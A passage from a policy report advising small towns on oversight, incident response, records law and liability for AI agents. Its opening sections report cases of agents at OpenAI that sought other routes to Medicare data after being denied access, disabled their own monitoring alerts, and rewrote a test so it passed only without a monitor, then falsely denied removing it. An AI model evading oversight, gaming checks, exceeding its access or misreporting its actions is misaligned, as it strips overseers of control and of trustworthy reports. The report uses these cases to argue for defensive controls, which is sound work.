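One of them involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal.

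OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the responsible agency at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

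People still disagree about whether this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a data source that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to break in. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. The tabled documents show that the agency confirmed a vulnerability, but that doesn't establish how the agent got the data. For a town, the more important fact is that an agent with a harmless research task kept looking for another way in after it was denied access to one source.

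In October, OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch their own misbehaviour. One agent disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team on October 3, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A researcher had told it not to post messages in the workplace chat program Slack during a search, and the agent took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that the monitor kept recording problems but nobody received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

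OpenAI found the other case on October 6. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying a design from existing code that had no monitor, so it removed the monitor from its own version. It also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that passed only if there was no monitoring. When the user asked if it had removed the monitor, it said no. OpenAI's systems did not automatically stop either agent. The company also saw several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

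OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation. In both cases, the agent treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken a safeguard. A permit supervisor who tells an agent not to bother the clerks during the spring rush could similarly lead it to suppress a warning.

These incidents don't show that agents commonly behave this way. All three agents worked inside OpenAI, and a permit agent with a narrow login and no open web access has far fewer opportunities to do so. Newer models may also exceed their instructions less often. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was also the model that falsely denied removing its monitor.

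### What a vendor's dashboard leaves out

A small town usually sees its agent's work through a dashboard that the vendor runs. When the alerts failed at OpenAI, the lack of warnings looked the same as a day without problems. To test its alerts, the example town can have its IT staff sign in as the agent once a month, try to open the finance system, and see whether the warning reaches their phones.

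The town should also compare the dashboard with its own records. If the dashboard lists 300 replies for the week and the mail system shows that the town sent 304, someone needs to find the other four. The same comparison works for status changes in the permit database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs. Two IT staff can manage a modest version of this by counting for ten minutes every Friday. They should not settle a mismatch by asking the agent what it did.

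Model developers offer some monitoring, but their warnings may never reach the town. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions after the fact. Depending on how the vendor's software connects to the model, OpenAI may be able to stop the agent, may only send an alert, or may not monitor the request at all. The vendor has to set up the alerts, and they don't provide a complete history. The town should ask which type of connection the product uses, who receives the alerts at night and how soon that person will phone the town.

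Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who said that agents generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without more AI. This is a serious problem for a company with thousands of agents, but a town with one agent and a daily limit can keep the volume low enough for a person to follow. The town should think carefully before letting the volume grow beyond that.

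The Medicare case also shows that a town may need to receive warnings about someone else's agent. The town should publish an email address for security reports and forward messages to the phones of both IT staff members, so that warnings don't sit unread until someone checks the inbox.

### Switching the agent off

The simplest protection at night is to run the agent only during office hours. A permit draft written at 3 a.m. has to wait for a clerk anyway, and the filter for emergencies doesn't depend on the agent. The IT staff should block the agent's login outside those hours as well as turning off its scheduled runs, because someone with a stolen key could try to use it at any time.

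The permit supervisor, her deputy, both IT staff and the police dispatcher should each have written authority to stop the agent without asking anyone. A false alarm would only delay a few replies. The dispatcher is on the list because someone answers that phone all night. She shouldn't have an administrator account, but the IT staff can give her a button that only disables the agent's login. The Canadian guide requires the off switch to be outside the agent, since typing "stop" into a chat window works only if the agent obeys.

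The order of the steps matters, because a hasty clean-up can destroy evidence:

1. Disable the agent's login and end its open sessions. In some systems, a program that has already signed in can keep working for an hour or more.
2. Cancel its keys to the mailbox, the permit database and the request queue, along with the vendor's own connection to the town's office software. Change any password the agent could have read in an email or file.
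3. Phone the vendor. Ask it to stop the agent on its computers, preserve its records and confirm the time in writing.
4. Copy the evidence to storage that neither the agent nor the vendor can reach.
5. List everything the agent did since the last time someone knew it was working properly.
6. Reverse the wrong changes and contact the residents they affected.

The evidence should include the original emails and attachments, the logs, the drafts and sent replies, and the agent's permissions and instructions as they stood at the time. OpenAI also tells developers to keep the identifiers of each request and response and a record of each tool the agent used. It advises them not to retry a stopped job automatically. Only the vendor is likely to have those identifiers, which is one reason for the town to call the vendor early. If the logs contain signs that an intruder was using the agent's login,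 the town should treat the incident as a cyberattack and call its insurer and the state before restoring anything.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Clerks should use the log of old and new values to reverse wrong changes one at a time, since restoring a backup would also erase correct work. They can't take back a letter that a resident has read, so they should phone the resident and then send a written correction. The town may also have to tell the public.

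Working by hand will be harder than it was before the town had an agent, because the office will have planned its day around three hours of review. In that time, a clerk can write about 22 of the 60 daily replies. At that rate, about 190 residents would still be waiting after five days. The town needs to decide in advance who will lend the permit office another five hours a day and which messages come first. It can send everyone else an automatic reply saying to expect a delay. Most stoppages should be much shorter than the recoveries from ransomware, but the plan should cover more than one day.

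The permit supervisor and the IT staff should decide together when to restart, without pressure from the vendor. They need to know what the agent did and which permission allowed it. They may never learn why the model did it, since OpenAI could not explain its own agents' behaviour. The IT staff should then remove or narrow that permission, issue new keys and rerun the town's tests. For the first two weeks, a clerk should approve every action, including sorting, and the agent should handle perhaps 20 messages a day. If nobody can work out what happened, the town should leave the agent off.

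### A one-hour drill

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing incident response plans regularly, but don't describe a drill. The example town can run one in an hour with the permit supervisor, a clerk, a dispatcher and the IT staff. On the morning of the drill, the supervisor puts three wrong entries into test records.

| Minutes | What the group does | What to write down |
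|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The supervisor reads out the problem: at 9 p.m. a resident calls to say that the town's reply contains her neighbour's deck plan | Who took charge |
| 5–15 | The dispatcher disables the real login, and the IT staff confirm that it no longer works | Minutes until the agent stopped |
| 15–25 | The IT staff cancel the keys and call the vendor's emergency number | Keys nobody could find; whether anyone answered |
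| 25–40 | The IT staff copy the logs, then find and reverse the three wrong entries | Entries they missed; minutes to fix the rest |
| 40–50 | The clerk answers two permit emails from a paper checklist | Questions the checklist didn't cover |
| 50–60 | The group lists what failed | One name and one date for each repair |

The drill should disable the agent's real login, because disabling a practice account doesn't show that the agent will stop. The town should tell the vendor to expect a drill but not when, so that the call tests how the vendor responds without preparation. It should repeat the drill every six months and whenever someone with authority to stop the agent leaves. At least one drill should be in the evening, when the IT staff are at home and the dispatcher has to find the stop button without help.

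## Answering to the public: records, notice, appeal and liability

If an agent sends a resident her neighbour's deck plan, the town must stop the agent and also answer to the public for the mistake. A company could apologise and keep its internal records private, but a town must open many of its records to anyone who asks, give reasons for its decisions and hear people before it takes certain things away from them. It must also serve people with disabilities and answer to an elected council. Residents can't go elsewhere, so these duties give them some of the protection that a company's customers get from competition.

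### Prompts, drafts and logs as public records

Whether an open-records law covers a document generally depends on what the document concerns, not on the program that produced it. Washington State's Public Records Act covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, in any form. That definition includes a clerk's prompt about a permit, the agent's draft and the log of the agent's actions. Definitions differ between states, so the example town should ask its attorney which records its own state's law covers, and treat all three as public records in the meantime.

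People began requesting government ChatGPT records soon after the tool appeared. Terse (2023), in *ChatGPT chat history*, requested all Seattle police ChatGPT sessions on city-owned devices in April 2023. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, reports that two public broadcasters later asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its logs slowly, in instalments.

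The logs contained information that the finished documents did not. ChatGPT had used a three-sentence prompt to write an entire letter from Everett's mayor asking a congressman to support a bill on police drones. Everett had told staff in July 2024 to label AI-generated material released for public policy decisions, but none of the records the reporters reviewed was labelled. In another log, ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments on Everett's long-term plan as worried about fast growth. A staff member who had read the comments challenged the summary because they thought the comments mostly supported more housing. Without the log, the people who commented could not have learned of the mistake or its correction.

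The cities released no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so nothing was saved. She called that work "transitory", a term for records with only short-term value, and said she now makes sure to log in. An agent always works through an account, so the town can save its records automatically if the contract gives the town the logs.

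Some logs need redaction. The Washington cities withheld computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation. The example town might withhold the parts of the agent's instructions that would help an attacker, if state law allows, but it should still be able to release what the agent wrote to residents.

The state's retention schedule decides how long a town must keep each record, usually according to its content. Where the schedule is silent about AI, the example town could start with these periods:

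| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, drafts and replies about a permit | As long as the permit file | They help explain the decision |
| Log of the agent's actions, with old and new values | As long as the files it changed | Staff need it to trace and reverse a change |
| Chatbot answers about rules, fees or deadlines | Until the time limit for related legal claims has passed | A resident may need to prove what the chatbot told her |
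| The agent's instructions, permissions and model version | As long as the replies produced under them | They show how the agent was set up on a given day |
| Trivial prompts, such as reformatting a list | Until nobody needs them | Many states treat such material as transitory |

A pending records request or lawsuit should stop all deletion.

A large records request could overwhelm a small office. The example town's agent writes 15,000 drafts a year. If a journalist asks for a year's drafts and a clerk needs two minutes to check each for private details, the work takes 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working year. The IT staff can reduce that work by having the log store names, addresses and attachments in separate fields and leaving those fields out of the export.

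### Reasons, notice and appeal

Under the US Constitution, a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away certain services or benefits that people have a legal claim to. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that before cutting off customers' service, a city-owned utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with the power to correct a mistake. A chatbot that explains the complaints process doesn't satisfy that duty unless the process leads to such an employee.

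Sorting a pothole report requires no hearing, but suppose the example town let an agent choose which households to disconnect for unpaid water bills. A family could lose its water because the agent matched a payment to the wrong account, and the staff at the counter might not be able to explain why.

Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's secret formula, and the teachers had no way to check their scores. In 2017, a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial, and the district later settled. An AI agent can make it harder to notice that a decision can't be checked, because the agent will readily write an explanation that may not describe how it reached its answer.

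The town should therefore justify its decision with a rule and a fact that a clerk has checked, such as "the ordinance requires ten feet, and your drawing shows no distance to the property line". If the clerk can't give a reason without asking the agent, she shouldn't send the decision.

Residents also need to know when they are dealing with software. The example town could put this notice above the box where people type their questions to a chatbot:

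> This is an automated assistant, not a town employee. It can explain permit rules and forms, but it cannot approve anything or change your application. Its answers can be wrong. Before you build, pay or let a deadline pass because of an answer, ask the permit office to confirm it in writing. Call [number] or visit the counter at Town Hall. We keep these conversations, and they may become public records, so please leave out Social Security numbers and medical details. If a wrong answer has cost you money, contact [name], permit supervisor.

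The chatbot's answers have to match the notice. The MyCity chatbot contradicted the warning on its own page, so the town should add "Can I rely on what you tell me?" to its test questions.

A letter that the agent drafted needs only a line or two of disclosure, such as "Software helped prepare this letter. [Clerk's name] checked it against your file." The disclosure must be true, so a clerk can't send the letter without checking it against the file.

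Suppose a resident did supply the measurement, but the agent missed it and the clerk accepted its suggestion to mark her application "waiting for applicant". Her route to a person could work as follows:

1. The town writes to her whenever an application's status changes. The letter gives the reason, any deadline and the clerk's name.
2. She objects by phone, on paper or at the counter. The clerk records the date and, where the law allows, pauses the deadline.
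3. Within three working days, the permit supervisor opens the original email and drawing and decides without using the agent.
4. If the resident still disagrees, the town manager reviews the case within ten working days. She can go directly to an appeals board or a court wherever the law lets her.
5. The supervisor searches other files for the same mistake.

The letter matters because a change of status can do harm even without a formal refusal. For example, an application might expire while the applicant believes the town is reviewing it. The town manager's review matters because the permit supervisor also owns the agent and may be reluctant to find fault with it.

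### Equal access

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires local governments to communicate as effectively with people who have disabilities as with everyone else. A chatbot fails that standard if a blind resident's screen reader can't find the text box, or if the session ends before someone who types slowly has finished. A 2024 Justice Department rule also sets a technical standard, WCAG 2.1 Level AA, for local governments' websites and apps, including those that contractors provide. The rule gives towns with fewer than 50,000 residents longer to comply than larger ones, but the duty to communicate effectively already applies to them.

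An agent can also slow down service for people who don't use it. If the clerk spends her morning approving email drafts, people who phone or send letters may wait longer than before. The town should put every request in one queue, whatever form it arrives in, and compare waiting times each month.

Federal rules on language access are weaker than they were. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by national origin, and federal agencies long interpreted this as a duty to help people with limited English. In March 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the federal guidance on that duty. The statute still applies, and some states and cities have their own language laws.

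An agent can draft a letter in Spanish in seconds, but a clerk who doesn't read Spanish can't check it. For letters that contain a deadline, a fee or a refusal, the town can pay a translator once for a set of standard paragraphs and let the agent fill in only the date, the address and the measurement. Anything unusual should go to a human translator.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$812 because its chatbot had misled him. The chatbot told Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for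 everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one page more accurate than another.

That was a small-claims decision about a Canadian company, so it binds no court in the United States, where people who rely on a government's wrong advice usually lose. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court refused to order payment because Congress had not authorised it.

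*Richmond* concerned federal funds, but many state courts are similarly reluctant to bind a city to an employee's mistake. They have good reason, because letting a clerk's error cancel a setback rule would harm the neighbours the rule protects. Some courts make exceptions when a resident reasonably relied on the advice and would otherwise suffer a serious injustice. California gives public bodies more protection, with a statute that bars claims over an employee's misrepresentation. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer would count as an employee's.

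Suppose a chatbot in the example town tells a resident that her deck may stand three feet from the property line, when the rule is ten. She builds it, a neighbour complains, and moving the deck costs $8,000.

| Party | What it probably pays | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Most or all of the $8,000 | The ten-foot rule still applies to her deck |
| Town | Staff time | Courts seldom hold a government to wrong advice |
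| Vendor | Nothing | Its contract is with the town, which has lost little |
| Model developer | Nothing | It has no contract with the resident or the town |

The loss falls on the person least able to spot the error. The town also has little financial reason to prevent the next error, since it keeps the savings from the chatbot while residents pay for its mistakes. A warning on the page may make the resident's position worse, because the town can argue that she shouldn't have relied on the answer, so the notice above offers written confirmation. The confirmation might not bind the town in court either, but a clerk will have looked up the rule before the resident pours concrete.

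The council can shift some of the loss back to the town. If state law allows, it could waive fines and refund permit fees for anyone who acted on a wrong answer, and set aside perhaps $5,000 a year for other losses. It can't waive a safety rule, and $5,000 wouldn't cover the deck. False claims are a smaller problem than with advice given over the counter, because staff can look up what the chatbot wrote. Few towns would adopt such a policy without pressure, but if a town thinks the likely payments would be too expensive, that is good evidence that its chatbot isn't ready.

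### AI laws that reach local governments

Texas has some of the most detailed AI rules for local governments. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, requires local governments to adopt a state code of ethics and minimum standards for high-stakes systems. It also requires a standard notice for any AI system that is public-facing or can change the outcome of a decision that significantly affects someone's access to a government service. The board of the state's technology agency adopted the code and standards in February 2026, and the agency was still working on notice templates in May, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

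If the example town were in Texas, its agent would probably fall outside the strictest category, which excludes narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. Checking water-aid applications for missing documents looks preparatory, but deciding who qualifies clearly isn't. The statute also treats an automated output as the main basis for a decision if no human gives it "meaningful consideration". A clerk who approves each recommendation in a few seconds may not meet that test.

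A separate Texas law, the Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has required government agencies since January 2026 to tell people that they are dealing with AI, before or when they start using the system. Agencies must disclose this even when it seems obvious. The disclosure must be in plain language but can be behind a link. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, apart from some sanctions on licensed professionals, and must first give the violator 60 days to fix the problem. Residents can complain online but can't sue under the law, so the woman with the misplaced deck would get no money from it.

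The same law overrides any local ordinance, resolution or rule on the use of AI. It is unclear whether that includes a council's rules for its own staff. That would be odd, because *S.B. No. 1964* requires local governments to adopt such standards, but a Texas town should ask its attorney before passing its own.

Texas also added AI to the cybersecurity training it requires of local governments, according to SPAG (2025), a regional association of Texas local governments. By May 2026, the state had certified 57 training programmes, so a small town there doesn't have to write its own.

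The European Union's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and sets stricter requirements for systems that help decide who gets essential public benefits. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the stricter requirements until at least December 2027. An American town with no operations in Europe can generally ignore the act, though its vendor may have to comply and might share its compliance paperwork.

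### What the council approves and residents can see

Councils usually control technology through contracts and budgets, and many vote only on purchases above a set price, even though price is a poor guide to how much power a council is handing over. The example town's agent costs $3,000 a year, so the council might never discuss it. An AI feature that arrives in a software update at no extra cost is even easier to miss.

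Councils may also approve text without knowing that AI wrote it. Everett's council adopted updates to the city's long-term plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text. Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version, and the mayor said many people had checked it. But council members won't know to ask how staff checked an AI-written passage unless someone tells them that AI wrote it.

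The example town's council should therefore vote on how the agent will be used as well as on whether to buy it. Staff can give the council two or three pages with the permission table, the test results and the name of the agent's owner. The council should also specify which changes would need another vote, such as giving the agent access to the payment system or any part in deciding who gets help with water bills. Council members can set limits, such as allowing only a person to cut off someone's water, without understanding how a language model works.

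San José, California, publishes a register of AI systems it has reviewed, describing what each one does and how the city uses it. Entries have included software that gives buses green lights and a service that translates public meetings. A resident who suspects that software handled her request can check the register first, and so can a journalist who would otherwise have to file a records request.

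A register lists only the systems staff know about, so it can miss a free account or a new feature in old software. It also describes systems rather than individual decisions, so a resident can't use it to find out why her application stalled. For a town with one agent, a single web page is enough. It should list the agent's task, vendor and model, what it can read and change, its latest test results and the person to contact. The permit supervisor can update the page whenever the vendor changes the model.

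### Telling residents about an attack

Reports filed under incident-reporting laws mostly go to other agencies. Minnesota's law, for example, keeps cities' reports private. A federal law, CIRCIA, will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but these requirements aren't in effect yet. Mascellino (2026) reported on November 10, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that the final rule had been under White House review since October 1. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

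The version CISA proposed in 2024 would cover local governments with at least 50,000 residents and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the example town could be covered because of its water system. Those thresholds may change. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many participants at CISA's public meetings in June asked the agency to narrow the rule, and that it made no commitment.

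It is less clear when an agent's own mistake must be reported. Minnesota defines an incident as an action taken using an information system that harms, or could harm, a system or the information in it. Read literally, this could include an agent marking the wrong permits as complete, although the state's guidance focuses on compromised accounts, systems and data. A reply that contains a neighbour's private details looks like "potential data exposure", which is on the state's list. A town that isn't sure whether a mistake qualifies should report it.

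Breach-notification laws do get word to residents, but often slowly. Pennsylvania municipalities must notify affected people within seven business days (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Breach of Personal Information Notification Act*), but that period starts at the "determination" of a breach (text published by FindLaw), so a long investigation can come first. Roanoke, Virginia, told residents about a breach three months after it happened, and one affected person wondered, "Why bother?" (Verrelli, *Roanoke tells city residents about data breach three months after it happened*, 2026). Upper Township, New Jersey, was warning residents in June 2026 about Social Security numbers and financial details stolen the previous October (GovTech, *Upper Township, N.J., Data Breach Exposed Personal Info*, 2026). St. Paul took almost a year to finish its count.

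York, Pennsylvania, a city of about 45,000, never disclosed the ransom its insurer paid after a ransomware attack on July 8, 2025. The attack cut staff off from email and disabled the payment kiosks at three city parking garages. DysruptionHub's *City of York, Pennsylvania, never disclosed 2025 ransomware payout* (2026), which draws on the York Daily Record's reporting, says that the insurer negotiated the demand down from $1 million to $500,000. The city paid a $25,000 deductible.

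When the newspaper asked that summer whether a security breach had caused the parking problems, Mayor Michael Helfrich repeatedly answered "no comment". Six days after the attack, the city's business administrator had written to colleagues that they should try to "control how the details about this situation are shared publicly". The council president postponed a news conference because of the ransom negotiations. Residents learned about the payment in February 2026, from an interview with Helfrich, who had left office, and from emails the newspaper obtained through a records request.

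The City of York's undated *Notice of Data Event* states that an intruder accessed or acquired files that may include Social Security numbers and medical information. It doesn't mention ransomware or a payment. Pennsylvania lets law enforcement delay such notices by written request, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, but York's notice states that this did not happen. Nobody has published the date the city determined there had been a breach, so it isn't possible to tell whether York met the seven-day deadline.

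In July, York had some good reasons to withhold its negotiating limit and unconfirmed details. Attackers who read that a city is desperate, or learn how much insurance it carries, can hold out for more. The city was also still investigating, and St. Paul's experience shows the risk of speaking too soon. But these reasons didn't justify withholding news of the attack itself, which the attackers already knew about. Residents could have used the warning, for example to freeze their credit or to distrust an odd email from City Hall. Negotiations were also no longer a reason for silence once the insurer had paid. Helfrich said the matter was resolved around September, five months before the newspaper's report.

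Two Pennsylvania counties were more open about their payments. The Record's *Pennsylvania county pays $350,000 cyberattack ransom* reported that Washington County announced it had authorised about $350,000. According to a memo quoted in WHYY's *Delaware County paid $25,000 in ransom during cyberattack*, Delaware County had already restored its systems from backups. Officials still recommended paying because the attackers threatened to release data and the county would pay only its $25,000 deductible.

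That memo gave voters something to debate. Insurance can make a ransom cheap for the government that decides to pay it, while the insurer, its other customers and future victims bear the cost. York's deductible was also $25,000, 5% of the ransom, but its residents couldn't debate the decision because they didn't know about it. Secret payments also distort public data on ransoms. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ransomware Attacks Prompt Tough Question for Local Officials* (2020) counted at least $1.9 million in local government ransoms in 2019, but it relied on media reports, which would miss a payment like York's.

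The example town should decide its disclosure rules before an attack, while officials have nothing to be embarrassed about. On the first day of an attack, it can say that it has suffered a cyberattack, which services are down and that personal data may be at risk. It should update residents at least weekly, even if little has changed, and notify the people whose data was taken as soon as it identifies them. Within 30 days of the end of any negotiations, the town manager should tell the council in public whether anyone paid a ransom, how much, and who supplied the money. The same rules can cover a serious failure by the agent, where the town has even less reason to wait because there is no criminal to negotiate with.

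## The minimum oversight, and who can supply it

A two-person office can't adopt every control that would make an agent safer, so it needs to know which are essential. The controls common to five recent guidance documents for public bodies running agents are a reasonable place to start.

### What published guidance agrees on

Four of the documents come from governments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their May 2026 guidance for organisations in five countries. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises Australia's federal government on technology, followed in June with its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. Digital NSW wrote for agencies in New South Wales, and the Government of Canada wrote for federal departments.

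The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026) is the only one of the five meant for American state and local agencies. It covers oversight, security, transparency and accountability. A federal website for agencies that pay cash assistance to poor families recommends it for working out where human review remains essential. The table compares the four government documents.

| | Five-country guidance | Australia (DTA) | New South Wales | Canada |
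|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person who answers for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a deputy |
| Access limited to the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, read-only where possible |
| Human control | Approval before high-impact actions | Approval, or a person who watches and can step in | The owner decides which actions need approval | Approval before almost any change to a record |
| Record of the agent's actions | Yes, and the agent can't edit it | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the agent can't edit it |
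| Testing before launch | Yes, including staged attacks | Yes, including the agent's use of its tools | Yes, in a low-risk pilot | Yes, including hostile inputs |
| A way to stop and recover | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a tested manual takeover | Yes, from outside the agent |
| Legal force | Advice | Federal agencies "are expected to apply" it | "Not mandatory" | Guidance for federal departments |
| Staff it assumes | Security testers and live monitoring | Engineers who can measure each agent's performance | Separate business and IT owners, and a team to manage releases | Privacy, security, legal and records experts |

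All four guides include the first six controls. They differ most on when a person must approve an action. Suppose the example town's agent is about to mark a permit file "waiting for applicant". Canada's guide calls for approval, because the action changes a record and a mistake could go unnoticed for weeks. Under the five-country guidance, approval depends on whether the town considers a delayed permit high-impact. The DTA would also let the agent make the change while a person watches. Digital NSW describes approval points as optional for the most independent agents.

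Having someone watch the agent would take more staff in the example town than having someone approve its actions, even though it sounds less demanding. A person would have to pay attention whenever the agent was running, whereas a clerk can approve a status change in about five seconds. Canada's rule is the strictest of the four, but it would probably also take a small office the least staff time to follow.

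The documents also disagree about which tasks are suitable. The five-country guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A cautious reader might take this to rule out even drafting permit replies, because permit files contain personal details. The Government of Canada says agents are often best suited to narrow internal work with limited permissions, where staff make the final decisions. The DTA, by contrast, expects the largest gains in high-volume public services.

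None of the four documents binds an American town. The DTA comes closest to writing rules, because it divides its criteria into what agencies "must" do and what they "should" do. But it calls the whole addendum best practice guidance, and IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that the DTA only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying the standard that includes the addendum. The Texas laws on government AI have more force than any of these documents, but they apply only in Texas.

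Some of the DTA's "must" items would also be beyond a small town's capacity. Agencies have to measure each agent's success rate, check that it passes the right values to its tools, and test how it behaves in adversarial situations. They must also explain how the system reaches its decisions, which the DTA suggests doing by recording the model's step-by-step reasoning.

Digital NSW's guide has the longest checklists, with 15 duties for an agent's owner, 17 checks before a pilot and 13 before full use. Only a few of these 45 items concern groups of agents that work together, so a town with one agent would still face about 40. The guide also sets a default limit of three to five agents per owner. That limit may suit a state department, but the owner in the example town is a permit supervisor who already has a full-time job.

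The most useful item for a town with few staff is in Canada's guide, which tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue. A town that can't write that plan shouldn't launch the agent, even if it can tick many other items.

### A floor at three levels

The six shared controls can be stricter for some systems than for others. A chatbot that reads only published pages can't leak a permit file, but it needs thorough testing because no employee reads its answers before residents do. An agent that drafts can see private files, but a clerk reviews its drafts before they reach a resident. An agent that acts can change records before anyone reviews the change.

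| Control | Chatbot that only answers | Agent that drafts | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named employee and a deputy | One named employee and a deputy | One named employee and a deputy |
| Access | Published pages only | Its own login, which can read only the files the task needs | Its own login, which can change only what the task needs |
| Human control | Staff read 20 conversations a week, and residents can ask a person to confirm an answer | A clerk approves every draft | A clerk approves anything that takes more than a few minutes to undo, and checks a weekly sample of the rest |
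| Record | Conversations and the model version | Drafts, corrections and approvals | Every change, with old and new values |
| Testing | 120 questions before launch and after each major change | The same questions and a four-week trial | The questions, the trial and a run on a copy of the town's data |
| Stopping | IT staff can take it offline | Staff can disable the login at any hour, and they practise twice a year | Staff can disable the login, and the agent has a daily limit and works only in office hours |

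Both kinds of agent also require the five readiness conditions, such as a tested backup. The chatbot needs a notice that it is software and can be wrong. At every level, the town should remove the system's access on the day it stops using the system. The DTA includes the agent's memory and tools in that shutdown, which matters because a forgotten connection to the permit inbox would keep working.

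The third level adds one control to the shared ones, a yearly review of the agent's permissions by someone outside the office. Without it, the two IT staff who set up the permissions would be checking their own work. The five-country guidance recommends outside reviews of this kind.

The minimum does not include staged attacks by specialists, live monitoring of the model's reasoning, or cryptographic proof that the agent is running unmodified code. These would all make an agent safer, but a town that needs them to feel comfortable has probably given its agent too much access.

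### What the floor costs

The estimates below use the example town's earlier figures. A full test takes 31 hours the first time and 11 hours after that, staff time costs $40 an hour, and the licence costs $3,000 a year. All other figures are assumptions.

| Staff hours | Chatbot that only answers | Agent that drafts | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting up, once** | **48** | **68** | **86** |
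| First test and one repeat | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Logins, records, notices and stop button | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| Trial and test on copied data | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Running, each year** | **100** | **188** | **246** |
| Two repeats of the test | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Weekly checks | 52 | 52 | 104 |
| IT upkeep | 26 | 104 | 104 |
| Drills and tests of the alerts | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| **Fees, each year** | **$3,000** | **$3,000** | **$4,600** |

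The extra $1,600 at the third level pays for one day of an outside reviewer's time. The table leaves out the time a clerk spends approving drafts, which comes to 750 hours a year at 60 drafts a day.

Whether a drafting agent is worth 188 hours of oversight a year depends mostly on volume. With 60 drafts a day, the agent saves 1,250 hours a year after the clerk's review. Subtracting the oversight, and another 75 hours to represent the licence fee, leaves almost 1,000. But if the clerk has to rewrite half the drafts, the saving before those deductions falls to 250 hours, and the town loses 13 hours a year overall.

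The town's original ten permit emails a day are too few to justify using the agent. In the better of the two earlier cases, the agent saved 117 hours a year after IT upkeep. The rest of the oversight takes 84 of those hours, and the licence costs more than the remaining 33 are worth. A town with so few messages would do better to fix its application form.

The chatbot costs $7,000 a year in staff time and fees. If a phone call takes an employee five minutes, the chatbot has to prevent about eight calls every working day to pay for itself. Residents might still value answers at midnight, and the council could decide they are worth paying for.

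### Whether towns could meet it

Many towns would probably ignore a minimum like this. Most ransomware attacks in Minnesota seem to go unreported despite the state's reporting law, and most of the Pennsylvania offices that Silva and colleagues surveyed had no policy on generative AI. If nobody inspects a town's oversight, the town will likely sign a form and do little else.

Towns that take the minimum oversight seriously may have to give up on agents, because the hours it requires hardly shrink with population. A village of 1,500 people needs about as many test questions and drills as the example town, but it might receive only five emails a day. Residents of the towns with the fewest staff to answer their emails would then be the last to benefit from agents.

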